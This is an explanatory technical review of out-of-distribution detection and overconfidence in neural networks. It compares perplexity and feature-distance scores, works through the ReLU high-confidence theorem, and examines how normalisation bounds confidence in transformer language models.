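Ren and colleagues also averaged the perplexity over ten runs with dropout left on, a way of averaging over many versions of a network that takes little compute. This raised the AUROC for CNN and the Daily Mail only to 0.497, but it helped more on other data, such as forum posts, where the AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.95. The distance scores needed only one pass through the fixed network. So this deterministic model's internal vectors contained the information that the articles were unfamiliar, but its token probabilities did not reflect it.

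Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (February 2026) reported the opposite order in *AP-OOD* for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile, a large and very mixed collection of text. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.78 over five collections that they counted as OOD, and Mahalanobis distance had 0.68. The table compares their results with those for the BBC summariser, using the plain distance for both models, not the relative one.

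| Model | Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC summariser | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| BBC summariser | Articles from 38 publications | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| BBC summariser | Reddit stories | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| BBC summariser | Forum discussions | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| BBC summariser | Chat dialogues | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-160M | 4chan posts | 0.65 | 0.35 |
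| Pythia-160M | Company annual reports | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-160M | Articles on long COVID | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-160M | Clinical notes | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-160M | Tweets | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The reversal probably comes from the setting, not from how the two groups calculated their scores. When Hofmann and colleagues reran the summariser tests, distance again did better than perplexity, averaging 0.86 against 0.64.

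One difference is that the summariser's perplexity was measured on summaries it had written itself, while Pythia's was measured on text written by people. A decoder favours likely tokens, so the summariser's output will often have low perplexity even when the article is strange. In the text Pythia was given, unusual words raise perplexity directly.

The breadth of the training data may matter too. BBC articles resemble one another, so their vectors may form a compact cluster whose mean is typical of them. The Pile contains so many kinds of text that its mean may not be typical of any of them. A 4chan post could then lie closer to the mean than an ordinary training document, which would explain why the AUROC of the distance score fell to 0.35 there.

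Which score works better also depends on the kind of shift. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) distinguishes background shift, such as a change of style or genre, from semantic shift, such as a new class. Across 14 pairs of English datasets, scores based on how probable the text is, such as perplexity, consistently beat scores based on a classifier's confidence under background shift but did worse under semantic shift. Tweets and clinical notes differ from most text in style as well as subject, which should favour perplexity. But that comparison didn't include feature distances, so it supports only part of the explanation.

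Hofmann and colleagues offer aleatoric uncertainty as a further reason why perplexity did better in translation than in summarisation. A source sentence has few good translations, so high perplexity is a sign that the sentence is unfamiliar, but an article has many good summaries, and a model may spread its probability over them even when the article is familiar. In their translation tests, perplexity averaged 0.72 and distance 0.71.

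The usual distance score loses information by averaging the token vectors, a weakness that their own method, AP-OOD, addresses. Suppose familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. AP-OOD learns which tokens to give more weight before averaging, and with all weights equal it reduces to the Mahalanobis distance. Its average AUROC on the Pythia tests was 0.87. On 4chan posts its AUROC was 0.88, but its FPR95 was also 0.88. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar texts would also have accepted 88% of the 4chan posts, so a detector with a fairly high AUROC can still be nearly useless at that threshold.

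These numbers also vary too much between studies to justify three decimal places. For the perplexity of translations of software texts, Ren and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.34 and Hofmann and colleagues reported 0.91. Both groups trained translation models on the same English–French data, but one trained for 2 million steps and the other for 100,000. For the plain distance on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the two groups reported 0.94 and 0.63. A single training run is therefore weak evidence for ranking detectors.

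### Do the detectors measure the wrong thing?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scores won't solve the problem, because neither confidence nor feature distance measures the probability that an input came from a different distribution. Confidence measures how strongly a classifier favors one of its labels over the others, and feature distance measures how unusual the model's internal vector for the input is.

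Their example is a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. It needs features that separate cats from dogs, but training doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes an aeroplane from both. If an aeroplane triggers the features that indicate a dog, the classifier will confidently label it a dog.

They reproduced this with a network trained to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they gave it images of dogs, the internal vectors almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an OOD AUROC of 0.537. No formula applied to these vectors could have done much better, because the network had never learned to tell dogs from cats.

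To find out how much of the problem remains in larger models, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the models' internal vectors for both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector can't do this, since nobody has the unfamiliar images in advance. They call the classifier's remaining error "irreducible", meaning that no feature-based method can avoid it. The error was still above 5% for a very large vision model pretrained on internet-scale data, when the classifier had to separate ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from a test set of photographs from other classes. "Irreducible" is a little too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate some of the images that the linear one could not.

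The same experiments show that irrelevant features weaken distance scores. Keeping only the directions that best separated the familiar from the unfamiliar images raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing which unfamiliar inputs the model will receive.

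A model's confidence can be low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which one to name even though the photograph is familiar. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with the unfamiliar ones, the confidence-based scores had an AUROC of only around 0.6. The classifiers were also about as confident on images of striped textures, which belong to none of the 1,000 classes, as on familiar photographs. Across 14 image models and three unfamiliar sets, the FPR95 of maximum softmax probability averaged 66.5%. It improved slowly with scale. On the photographs from other classes, it was 83% for a small network and 56% for the very large one.

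Li and colleagues' language test used a BART model that others had fine-tuned on Multi-NLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. They then tried two other datasets. SNLI has the same task and labels, but its first sentences are image captions. QNLI comes from questions about Wikipedia. Four confidence-based scores had an FPR95 of 0.95 to 0.96 on SNLI, about what a score with no information would give. On QNLI, the FPR95 was 0.83 to 0.88 in their detailed results, though they report it as above 0.92 in the main text.

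One might expect generative models to avoid the problem, because they estimate the probability p(x) of the input itself. Li and colleagues object that a low p(x) is still not the right quantity. By Bayes' rule,

p(OOD | x) ∝ p(x | OOD) / p(x),

so the answer also depends on how likely the input is under the other distribution, about which p(x) contains no information.

They illustrate this with numbers on a line. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A generative model that learns the familiar curve exactly ranks values by their distance from 0, and its OOD AUROC is 0.86. If the model instead wrongly places the familiar curve far to the left, it ranks larger values as more unusual. This happens to be the best possible ranking, so the AUROC rises to 0.92 even though the model fits the data worse.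 Li and colleagues found the same effect with a generative model of ImageNet features, where detection improved steadily as they made the model's fit worse.

The perplexity of an input text is a likelihood of this kind, so the objection applies to the Pythia results. Annual reports are full of standard wording, which is easy to predict even in a type of document the model has rarely seen. That may be why perplexity scored 0.48 on them and 0.99 on tweets.

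The objection is weaker against the relative distance that Ren and colleagues used. Up to a constant, the Mahalanobis distance is −2 log p(z) under a bell curve fitted to the training vectors. Subtracting the background distance therefore gives 2 log(p₀(z)/p(z)), where p₀ is the background density. This has the same form as the ratio in Bayes' rule, with web text used in place of the unknown unfamiliar inputs, so the method works to the extent that web text resembles those inputs.

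Li and colleagues found the same dependence when they added an "anything else" class to a classifier. When the training examples for that class were cups and skyscrapers, the classifier recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. Training a model to be uncertain on a large set of outliers improved detection in most of their tests, but lowered accuracy on mildly altered images by more than 10%. They also dispute that epistemic uncertainty would work better, because it shrinks as training data grow.

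Their argument shows that detection isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that detectors usually fail, and some of the AUROCs above are close to 1. It also applies most directly to networks trained from scratch on a few classes. Learning to predict all kinds of text during pretraining can lead a language model to represent many differences that a later fine-tuning task doesn't need.

### When staying confident is correct

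High uncertainty on any unfamiliar input raises a model's OOD AUROC. That is reasonable when a dog classifier receives a picture of a truck, but much less reasonable when the input has a right answer and the model can predict it.

Suppose a model answers 90% of familiar questions and 90% of unfamiliar ones correctly, with zero calibration error and the same distribution of confidence on both sets. Its OOD AUROC is then 0.5 and its FPR95 is 0.95, the values an uninformative score would give. By these metrics, its confidence fails to detect unfamiliar questions, even though the model is as accurate and well calibrated on them as on familiar ones.

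The BART result on SNLI may be a case of this. SNLI has the same three labels as Multi-NLI, and its creators collected it in much the same way. Li and colleagues don't report BART's accuracy on SNLI. In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) measured the accuracy of six other models trained on Multi-NLI. The accuracy of BERT, an early pretrained language model, fell only from 84.0% on Multi-NLI to 80.4% on SNLI. The other five models fell by 8 to 11 percentage points.

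An accuracy drop like BERT's should lower confidence only slightly. If a perfectly calibrated model gave every answer a confidence of either 0.95 or 0.65, 63% of its answers would have the higher confidence at 84.0% accuracy, and 51% would at 80.4%. Its OOD AUROC would be 0.56. Even this model's confidence would barely distinguish the two datasets, so the detector's failure on SNLI is weak evidence that BART is overconfident there.

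Results from BERT don't show that BART is well calibrated, because they are different models. An FPR95 of 0.95 doesn't show it either, since a model that is badly overconfident on both datasets could also have that score. Comparing BART's accuracy with its average confidence on SNLI would settle the question, and both are easy to measure. QNLI supports Li and colleagues better, because it pairs a question with a sentence that may contain the answer, and a sentence can't imply or contradict a question.

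A more revealing test would use SICK, an older dataset with the same three labels. BERT's accuracy there was only 55.0%, 29 points lower than on Multi-NLI. A model whose confidence hardly changed on either SNLI or SICK would have an OOD AUROC near 0.5 on both, even though that confidence would be roughly justified on SNLI and far too high on SICK. However, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis observed that SICK seems to define contradiction more narrowly, so some of the lost accuracy may come from a change in what counts as the right answer, which no uncertainty score could be expected to predict.

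Legal texts in Ren and colleagues' translation tests are a clearer example. They were counted as OOD, and every score tried had an AUROC of 0.51 or less on them. But the model translated legal texts better than any others, with an automatic quality score of 0.78, against 0.67 for held-out text from its own training distribution. The legal texts shared a great deal of vocabulary with the training data. In this case the label "OOD" was misleading, and it was correct not to flag the texts.

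The opposite mistake occurred with a set of news articles from 2014. The relative distance of the input separated these articles from familiar text fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80, but the model translated them better than familiar text. A system that refused to translate inputs flagged by this distance would have rejected articles that the model could translate well.

For inputs that have right answers, calibration error and error AUROC on the shifted set are more informative than OOD AUROC. Li and colleagues similarly note that developers build image models to give the same answer when the background or lighting changes, so it makes little sense to expect their confidence to reveal such changes.

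### From unfamiliar inputs to wrong answers

Users mostly care whether an answer is right, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs helps with that only if the model makes more errors on those inputs. Ren and colleagues tested this by having people rate summaries of 100 texts from each of four sources. They measured how well each score agreed with the ratings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

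Within the BBC articles, the τ with summary quality was 0.26 for perplexity and 0.02 for the relative distance of the input. With all four sources pooled, it was 0.30 for perplexity and 0.34 for the distance. The distance predicted that chats would produce worse summaries than news, but not which BBC summaries were bad. Perplexity was better at ranking the BBC summaries but weak within the chats, where its τ fell to 0.07. Adding the two rankings, with the distance computed on the summaries instead of the inputs, gave a τ of 0.42 on the pooled set, higher than either score alone.

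In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (February 2026) use OOD scores to look for wrong answers directly, counting any incorrect answer as a hallucination. They treat the prediction of each token as a classification, with the whole vocabulary as the classes, and adapt two scores from image classification.

One of them measures how far the hidden vector h is from the point where a different token would take the lead. For the top token a and an alternative c, this distance is

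D = (zₐ − z_c) / ‖wₐ − w_c‖

where the numerator is the gap between their logits and the denominator is the distance between their learned vectors. With a logit gap of 3, the softmax gives odds of about 20 to 1 regardless of the denominator. But if the two vectors are 0.5 apart, h would have to move 6 units before c overtook a, and if they are 3 apart, it would have to move only 1 unit. Liu and colleagues scale this distance by the size of h, average it over the likeliest alternatives and then over all the tokens in the answer. A small average suggests an error.

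The other score measures how closely h points in the direction of the top token's learned vector. It requires the mean of the training vectors, which is impractical to compute for a language model whose training data are enormous and often secret. Liu and colleagues instead use the point at which all the logits are as equal as possible, which is zero in models without the constants bᵢ.

They tested both scores on commonsense and mathematics questions with two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Across the six combinations of model and question set, the distance score had an error AUROC of 0.69 to 0.78, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 for perplexity. Three methods that compare sampled answers had error AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.76 with three samples per question. The new scores add almost no running time because they use vectors the model already computes.

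These gains are useful, but an error AUROC of 0.69 still means the wrong answer gets the higher confidence in nearly a third of pairs of a wrong and a right answer. One of the test sets has only 254 questions, so differences of two or three points there could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues report that the advantage can also shrink on trivia questions, where answers are only a few tokens long and there is little to average over.

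The method takes its scores from OOD detection, but the experiments used them to separate right answers from wrong ones on standard benchmarks, not familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. A model can get a familiar question wrong by making an arithmetic mistake. The results therefore show that hidden vectors contain information about errors that perplexity doesn't capture, but not how many of those errors were due to unfamiliar material.

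## Why can a neural network be most confident where it has seen no data?

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large class of neural networks becomes more confident far from the training data. As an input moves further away in almost any direction, the top softmax probability approaches 1. The proof depends only on the kind of function these networks compute, not on the training data or the network's accuracy.

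### Following a straight line out of the data

The networks in question use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(t) = max(0, t).

Each unit is therefore either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

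f(x) = Vx + a.

Row vₖ of the matrix V determines how the logit of class k responds to the input. The points where units switch on or off divide the input space into regions, each with its own V and a. There are finitely many regions, because N units have at most 2ᴺ on–off patterns. Each region is convex, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, which moves it along a straight line away from the origin. This line can't leave a region and come back, because convexity would place the whole stretch in between inside the region as well. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must at some point enter one that it never leaves. From there on, V and a stay the same, and the logit gap between classes k and l is

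α(vₖ − vₗ) · x + (aₖ − aₗ).

The last term is constant and the rest grows in proportion to α. If k is the class whose row has the largest product with x, the difference between its logit and every other class's logit grows without limit, so its softmax probability tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no region's V has two identical rows. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, since it's hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant. If a region does violate it, the theorem fails only for inputs in that region. The theorem also excludes directions in which two classes tie exactly, such as those parallel to the boundary between them, but the probability of randomly choosing such a direction is zero.

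### An example with one hidden unit

Suppose a network has a single input x, with training data between 0 and 1, and one ReLU unit. The logit of class A is 2 · max(0, x) and the logit of class B is always 1. For positive x, the gap between the two logits is 2x − 1, so the boundary between the classes is at x = 0.5. At x = 1, the edge of the training data, the gap is 1 and the confidence in A is 0.73. At x = 5, far outside the training data, the gap is 9 and the confidence is 0.9999.

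For negative x the unit is off, so B leads by 1 and confidence in B stays at 0.73 however far out the input is. The condition excludes this case because both rows of V are zero and therefore identical. In a larger network, some units are usually on whichever direction the input moves in, and their contributions to the classes rarely match exactly.

Temperature scaling can't remove the effect. A temperature of 2 halves the gap, which lowers the confidence at x = 5 to 0.989, but the halved gap still grows without limit, and by x = 10 the confidence is back to 0.9999. Refusing to answer below a confidence threshold also fails, because inputs far enough from the training data pass any threshold below 1.

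Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function (RBF) networks, an older design that compares the input with each training example xₗ. The logit of class k is

fₖ(x) = Σₗ cₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²),

where the cₖₗ are learned weights and γ determines how quickly an example's influence fades. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero. All the logits are then nearly equal, and the softmax gives each class about the same probability.

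Suppose an RBF network has one training example of class B at 0 and one of class A at 1, and A's score minus B's is 3[exp(−(x − 1)²) − exp(−x²)]. The table compares this network's confidence in A with the ReLU network's.

| Input x | ReLU network | ReLU network, temperature 2 | RBF network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.989 | 0.50 |
| 10 | above 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.50 |

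Hein and colleagues also derive a distance from the training data beyond which an RBF network's class probabilities are guaranteed to be nearly equal. For this network, any input more than about 2.4 units from both training examples is guaranteed to get probabilities between 0.49 and 0.51.

ReLU and RBF networks are both deterministic, but a ReLU network's logits grow with distance from the training data, while an RBF network's fade. Determinism alone therefore can't explain high confidence far from the data, although a single ReLU network can't avoid it. Hein and colleagues described finding neural networks that share RBF networks' guarantee of low confidence far from the data as a very important open problem.

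### Other measures of uncertainty

Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, asked whether other uncertainty measures avoid the problem. In medical data, one value in a patient's record may be extreme while the rest are ordinary, so they scaled a single feature instead of the whole input. They proved that the output probabilities converge to fixed values if V has no zero entries in the region where the input ends up. If the scaled feature also affects every class's logit differently, the probability of one class tends to 1.

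The result extends to groups of ReLU networks, such as ensembles or repeated runs with dropout left on. As the feature grows, four measures settle at fixed values: the top probability, entropy, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, and mutual information. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, and it is high when the networks disagree.

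This fixed value can still be high. Suppose ten networks are each certain far from the data, but seven choose class A and three choose class B. The average probability of A is 0.7, and the mutual information is 0.61, close to its two-class maximum of 0.69. Both values stay the same as the input moves further away. This would still be a good warning if familiar inputs have a mutual information near zero. But if all ten networks agreed, the mutual information would be zero and give no warning.

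Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such models can't reliably detect OOD inputs, which is right in that nothing guarantees the networks will disagree on those inputs. But they acknowledge that detection could succeed if the networks are diverse enough. In their tests on a two-dimensional artificial dataset, a single network, dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had large, open-ended areas of constant certainty. These areas were less apparent with an ensemble trained to encourage differences among its members. These tests don't establish whether averaging over many models eliminates overconfidence in practice.

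They also left open whether the results extend to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models have used. A single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens out in the other, but a network of them can grow in both. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a network of 64 GELU units to reproduce x² for x between −3 and 3. Outside that range, its output grew roughly linearly in both directions, because the 34 units with positive input weights grew at large positive x and the 30 with negative weights grew at large negative x. Across a range of network sizes, 14 of 15 trained networks did the same. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off instead.

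These networks predicted a number rather than a class, but the argument of Hein and colleagues depends on the growth of the outputs. If a classifier's logits grow this way at different rates, its confidence tends to 1. With bounded units, the logits are also bounded, so confidence stays below 1, though it can still be very high.

### Why training keeps raising the logits

The theorem applies to any weights that meet its condition, even random ones, but training affects how soon confidence becomes extreme. Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative log-likelihood of the correct labels. With two classes, an example whose correct class leads by a logit gap of m adds log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) to the loss, which is 0.31 for a gap of 1, 0.13 for a gap of 2, 0.018 for a gap of 4 and 0.0003 for a gap of 8.

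Suppose a network already labels every training example correctly. Doubling the weights and biases of its last layer doubles every gap between class scores, which lowers the loss without changing any predicted label. No finite weights minimize the loss, so training tends to keep increasing them unless a penalty offsets this.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens for linear classifiers when some straight boundary separates the classes perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to lower the loss, then drives the loss to zero and the size of the weights to infinity. After t steps the weights are

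w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ points in the direction that leaves the widest margin between the boundary and the nearest examples. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The growth is slow. Each tenfold increase in the number of steps adds about 2.3 to the logit gap of the nearest examples, which multiplies the odds in favour of their labels by ten.

According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li extended the result on the direction of the weights to homogeneous deep networks in 2020. In a homogeneous network, scaling all the weights by a factor scales the output by a power of that factor. A ReLU network without bias terms is one example.

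Larger weights also raise confidence on inputs the network has never seen. In the one-unit example, tripling both logits changes the gap from 2x − 1 to 6x − 3. Confidence then reaches 0.9999 at x = 2 instead of x = 5, so training has moved the region of near certainty closer to the data.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, proved that growing weights can make a linear classifier poorly calibrated when it has more weights than training examples and the labels are partly random. Suppose an input belongs to class A 70% of the time. The classifier has enough weights to fit every training label, including the less likely ones. As its weights grow, its probabilities all go to 0 or 1, while the true probability remains 0.7. The calibration error of gradient descent run to convergence therefore stays above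 a positive constant. If training stops at the right time, the error shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

The proof's stopping time depends on the true probabilities, which nobody knows in practice, so the guarantee assumes ideal tuning. *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) proves a similar guarantee for shallow ReLU networks, but doesn't prove that stopping early is necessary. Both results concern test data from the training distribution.

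Experiments on deep networks fit this account. When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer image classifier, its loss on test images rose late in training while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so its labels were improving while its probabilities got worse. Calibration improved when they strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and kept improving well past the strength that gave the best accuracy. They did not claim causality, but *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) lists the rise in confidence during training, which larger weights can produce, among the key causes of miscalibration.

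*Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence on unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tracked the length of its logit vector. The length kept growing during training, both for CIFAR-10 images and for unfamiliar photographs of house numbers. They then changed the loss to depend only on the vector's direction, which removed the incentive to make it longer. Averaged over six unfamiliar datasets, the FPR95 of softmax confidence fell from 49.5% to 15.7%. For a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it fell less, from 79.8% to 58.5%.

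The improved network is as deterministic as the original, so at least part of the problem came from the loss. Smaller logits alone probably don't explain the gain, because shrinking every logit in a two-class network by the same factor doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence. The new loss must also have changed what the network learned. The experiment tested detection but did not test calibration.

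### Confidence often falls on real unfamiliar images

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports that softmax confidence usually detects OOD inputs moderately well, with AUROCs from 75% to 99% on common image benchmarks. Confidence therefore doesn't simply rise with unfamiliarity, because it would then detect OOD inputs worse than chance. Methods designed to capture epistemic uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 percentage points to the AUROC.

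Hein and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. They trained networks on four image collections and measured average confidence on test images from the same collection, on images from other collections, on random noise, and on noise altered to maximize the network's confidence.

| Training images | Familiar images | Other collections | Noise | Altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.99 | 0.49 to 0.82 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
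| House numbers | 0.98 | 0.72 to 0.73 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.75 | 0.53 to 0.59 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

Average confidence was lower on every unfamiliar collection than on the familiar images, but it was still far too high. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.80 on house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. Assigning equal probability to each class would have given 0.10. The altered noise shows that a network can assign near-total confidence to inputs that don't resemble its training data, but Hein and colleagues had to search for those inputs.

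Pearce and colleagues give two reasons for the drop. One is the arrangement of the classes in the last layer. Ignoring the constants, which tend to be small, a class's logit is

zᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖h‖ cos θᵢ,

where θᵢ is the angle between the class's learned vector wᵢ and the hidden vector h. Training spreads the class vectors about evenly, so with three classes they are roughly 120° apart, and it pushes familiar images into tight clusters along them. This leaves a lot of space near the boundaries between classes, where confidence is lower than for almost any familiar image.

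Pearce and colleagues tested whether the arrangement matters by training a small network on three handwritten digits, with the class vectors frozen in various positions, and using pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy was above 99% in every case. The OOD AUROC was 98.9% with evenly spread vectors, but only 70% to 74% with three poor arrangements.

The other reason is that a deep network's layers learn to respond to whatever distinguishes the training classes, such as the strokes of a digit. An unfamiliar image usually contains fewer of these features, or has them in odd combinations, so the network's hidden vector for it tends to be shorter and to point between the classes. A shorter vector produces smaller logits, which lowers the softmax confidence as a higher temperature would.

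For example, suppose a network has three class vectors of length 1, spaced 120° apart. A familiar image whose hidden vector has length 6 and points straight along one of them gets a confidence of 0.9998. If the hidden vector has length 2 instead, the confidence is 0.91, and if it also points 40° away from that class vector, the confidence drops to 0.75.

Pearce and colleagues checked the filtering by training a network on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels and then feeding it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence all had features that resembled digits. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) likewise reports that predictions often move towards a constant as inputs become more unfamiliar. This constant is typically close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input.

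Pearce and colleagues argue that simple diagrams of ReLU networks don't show this filtering because, with only one or two input features, there is nothing to filter. The easiest way to make an outlier in such a diagram is to scale up a training example's feature values, which also lengthens its hidden vector. Real unfamiliar images are rarely scaled-up versions of familiar ones.

They also estimated why softmax confidence still fails as often as it does. Across five image collections, entropy had an average OOD AUROC of 88.4%, while a score based on how unusual the hidden vector was had 92.6%. They attribute this 4.2-point difference mainly to extrapolation, where unfamiliar images land in high-confidence areas outside the training clusters. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points, the gap between 92.6% and a perfect 100%, to overlap, where unfamiliar images land inside the clusters, as the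 dogs did among the cats in Li and colleagues' experiment.

This split is approximate. The 4.2 points include the effect of ambiguous familiar images, and any weakness in the second score counts as overlap. With a network pretrained on a large image collection, the AUROC of entropy rose to 99.5% and overlap almost vanished. But that test also used different datasets, such as satellite images and flowers, which are probably easier to tell apart.

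### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes a limit and doesn't specify how far away an input must be to produce high confidence. Hein and colleagues measured this by multiplying noise images by a growing factor until confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for the network trained on digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so valid images can't approach the theorem's limit, and most of these enlarged inputs weren't valid images. But when Hein and colleagues cut the values back to the valid range, at least 98.7% of the resulting noise images still had a confidence above 95%.

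Most OOD inputs that matter in practice are not far from the training data in this sense. A photograph of an unknown animal has the same range of pixel values as a photograph of a known one. Hein and colleagues tried to reduce overconfidence by training networks to have low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise their confidence. Their results suggest that near and far inputs are different problems. For the CIFAR-10 network, the training reduced average confidence on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26, but average confidence stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training data. The theorem still applied to the new network, but the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

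High confidence far from the training data is sometimes correct. Suppose a classifier learns to tell ice from liquid water using temperatures between −10 °C and 10 °C at normal pressure. It will assign a probability near 1 to liquid at 50 °C, which is correct, and an even higher probability at 150 °C, where water is steam. An RBF network would have low confidence in both cases. Whether extrapolation is safe depends on facts that aren't in the training data, in this case that water boils at 100 °C.

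Applying the theorem to text is harder still, because a token can't be scaled up the way a pixel's brightness can. Ulmer and Cinà leave discrete inputs to future work. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also rescale their internal vectors in a way the proof doesn't cover.

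## Does the same argument hold for transformer language models?

Hein and colleagues' proof that confidence approaches 1 far from the training data doesn't carry over to transformer language models. The proof multiplies the input by ever larger numbers, which is possible with an image's pixel values but not with text. A transformer also rescales its last hidden vector to a limited length before computing the logits, so the logits are bounded. But the bound is high enough that the model can still assign a probability close to 1 to a wrong answer.

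### Text can't be scaled up

A language model turns each token into a vector by looking it up in a table. Multiplying the vector for "cat" by 50 gives a vector that isn't in the table, so no text can produce it. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens. Because that number is finite, there is no infinite line of inputs along which confidence could approach 1. An unfamiliar text is usually a new combination of familiar tokens.

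Vectors could still grow inside the network. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector for every token. Most models normalise what goes into each layer, but this doesn't limit the running sum. The standard design therefore normalises the sum once more, just before the output. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, prove that this last step bounds the result. For a vector z with d entries, layer normalisation computes

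LN(z) = γ ⊙ (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The gains γ and constants β are learned. The squared entries of z − μ add up to dσ², so the vector has a length of at most √d after the division. Multiplying by the gains stretches it by at most the largest gain, which gives

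‖LN(z)‖ ≤ maxᵢ|γᵢ| · √d + ‖β‖

for every possible z. The right-hand side depends only on the learned weights, so no input can exceed it. The same kind of bound holds for RMS normalisation, a simpler version that skips the subtraction of the mean. According to Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, virtually all widely used language models have a final normalisation layer.

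RMS normalisation also gives almost exactly the same result for a vector and for ten times that vector, which stops confidence from growing with the vector's length. In Pearce and colleagues' image classifiers, unfamiliar images tended to have shorter hidden vectors, which lowered confidence. A language model would lose this safeguard because the final normalisation would scale short vectors up to the usual length.

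### How much confidence the bound allows

Suppose the hidden vector has 4,096 dimensions, all the gains are 1 and there are no added constants. After RMS normalisation its length is √4,096 = 64. If every token's output vector has length 1, each logit lies between −64 and 64, and two logits can differ by up to 128.

With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, a token that leads all the others by m has probability

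p = 1 / (1 + 99,999 e⁻ᵐ).

| Lead over all other tokens | Probability of the top token |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.989 |
| 20 | 0.9998 |

A lead of 16.1 over the other logits gives the top token 99% confidence, and that is only an eighth of the largest possible lead. The top token's logit is 64 times the cosine of the angle between the hidden vector and that token's output vector, so an angle of about 75° gives a logit of 16. If the other logits are near zero, the model is nearly certain even though the two vectors are not closely aligned.

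A hidden vector pointing in a random direction would probably not produce a confident prediction. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/64. If the output vectors were also spread at random, most logits would lie between −2 and 2, and the top token's probability would be well under 1%. Real models have unequal gains and output vectors that are far from random, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show that high confidence depends on the hidden vector's direction, so an unfamiliar text gets a confident answer if its hidden vector points in a direction that strongly favours one token.

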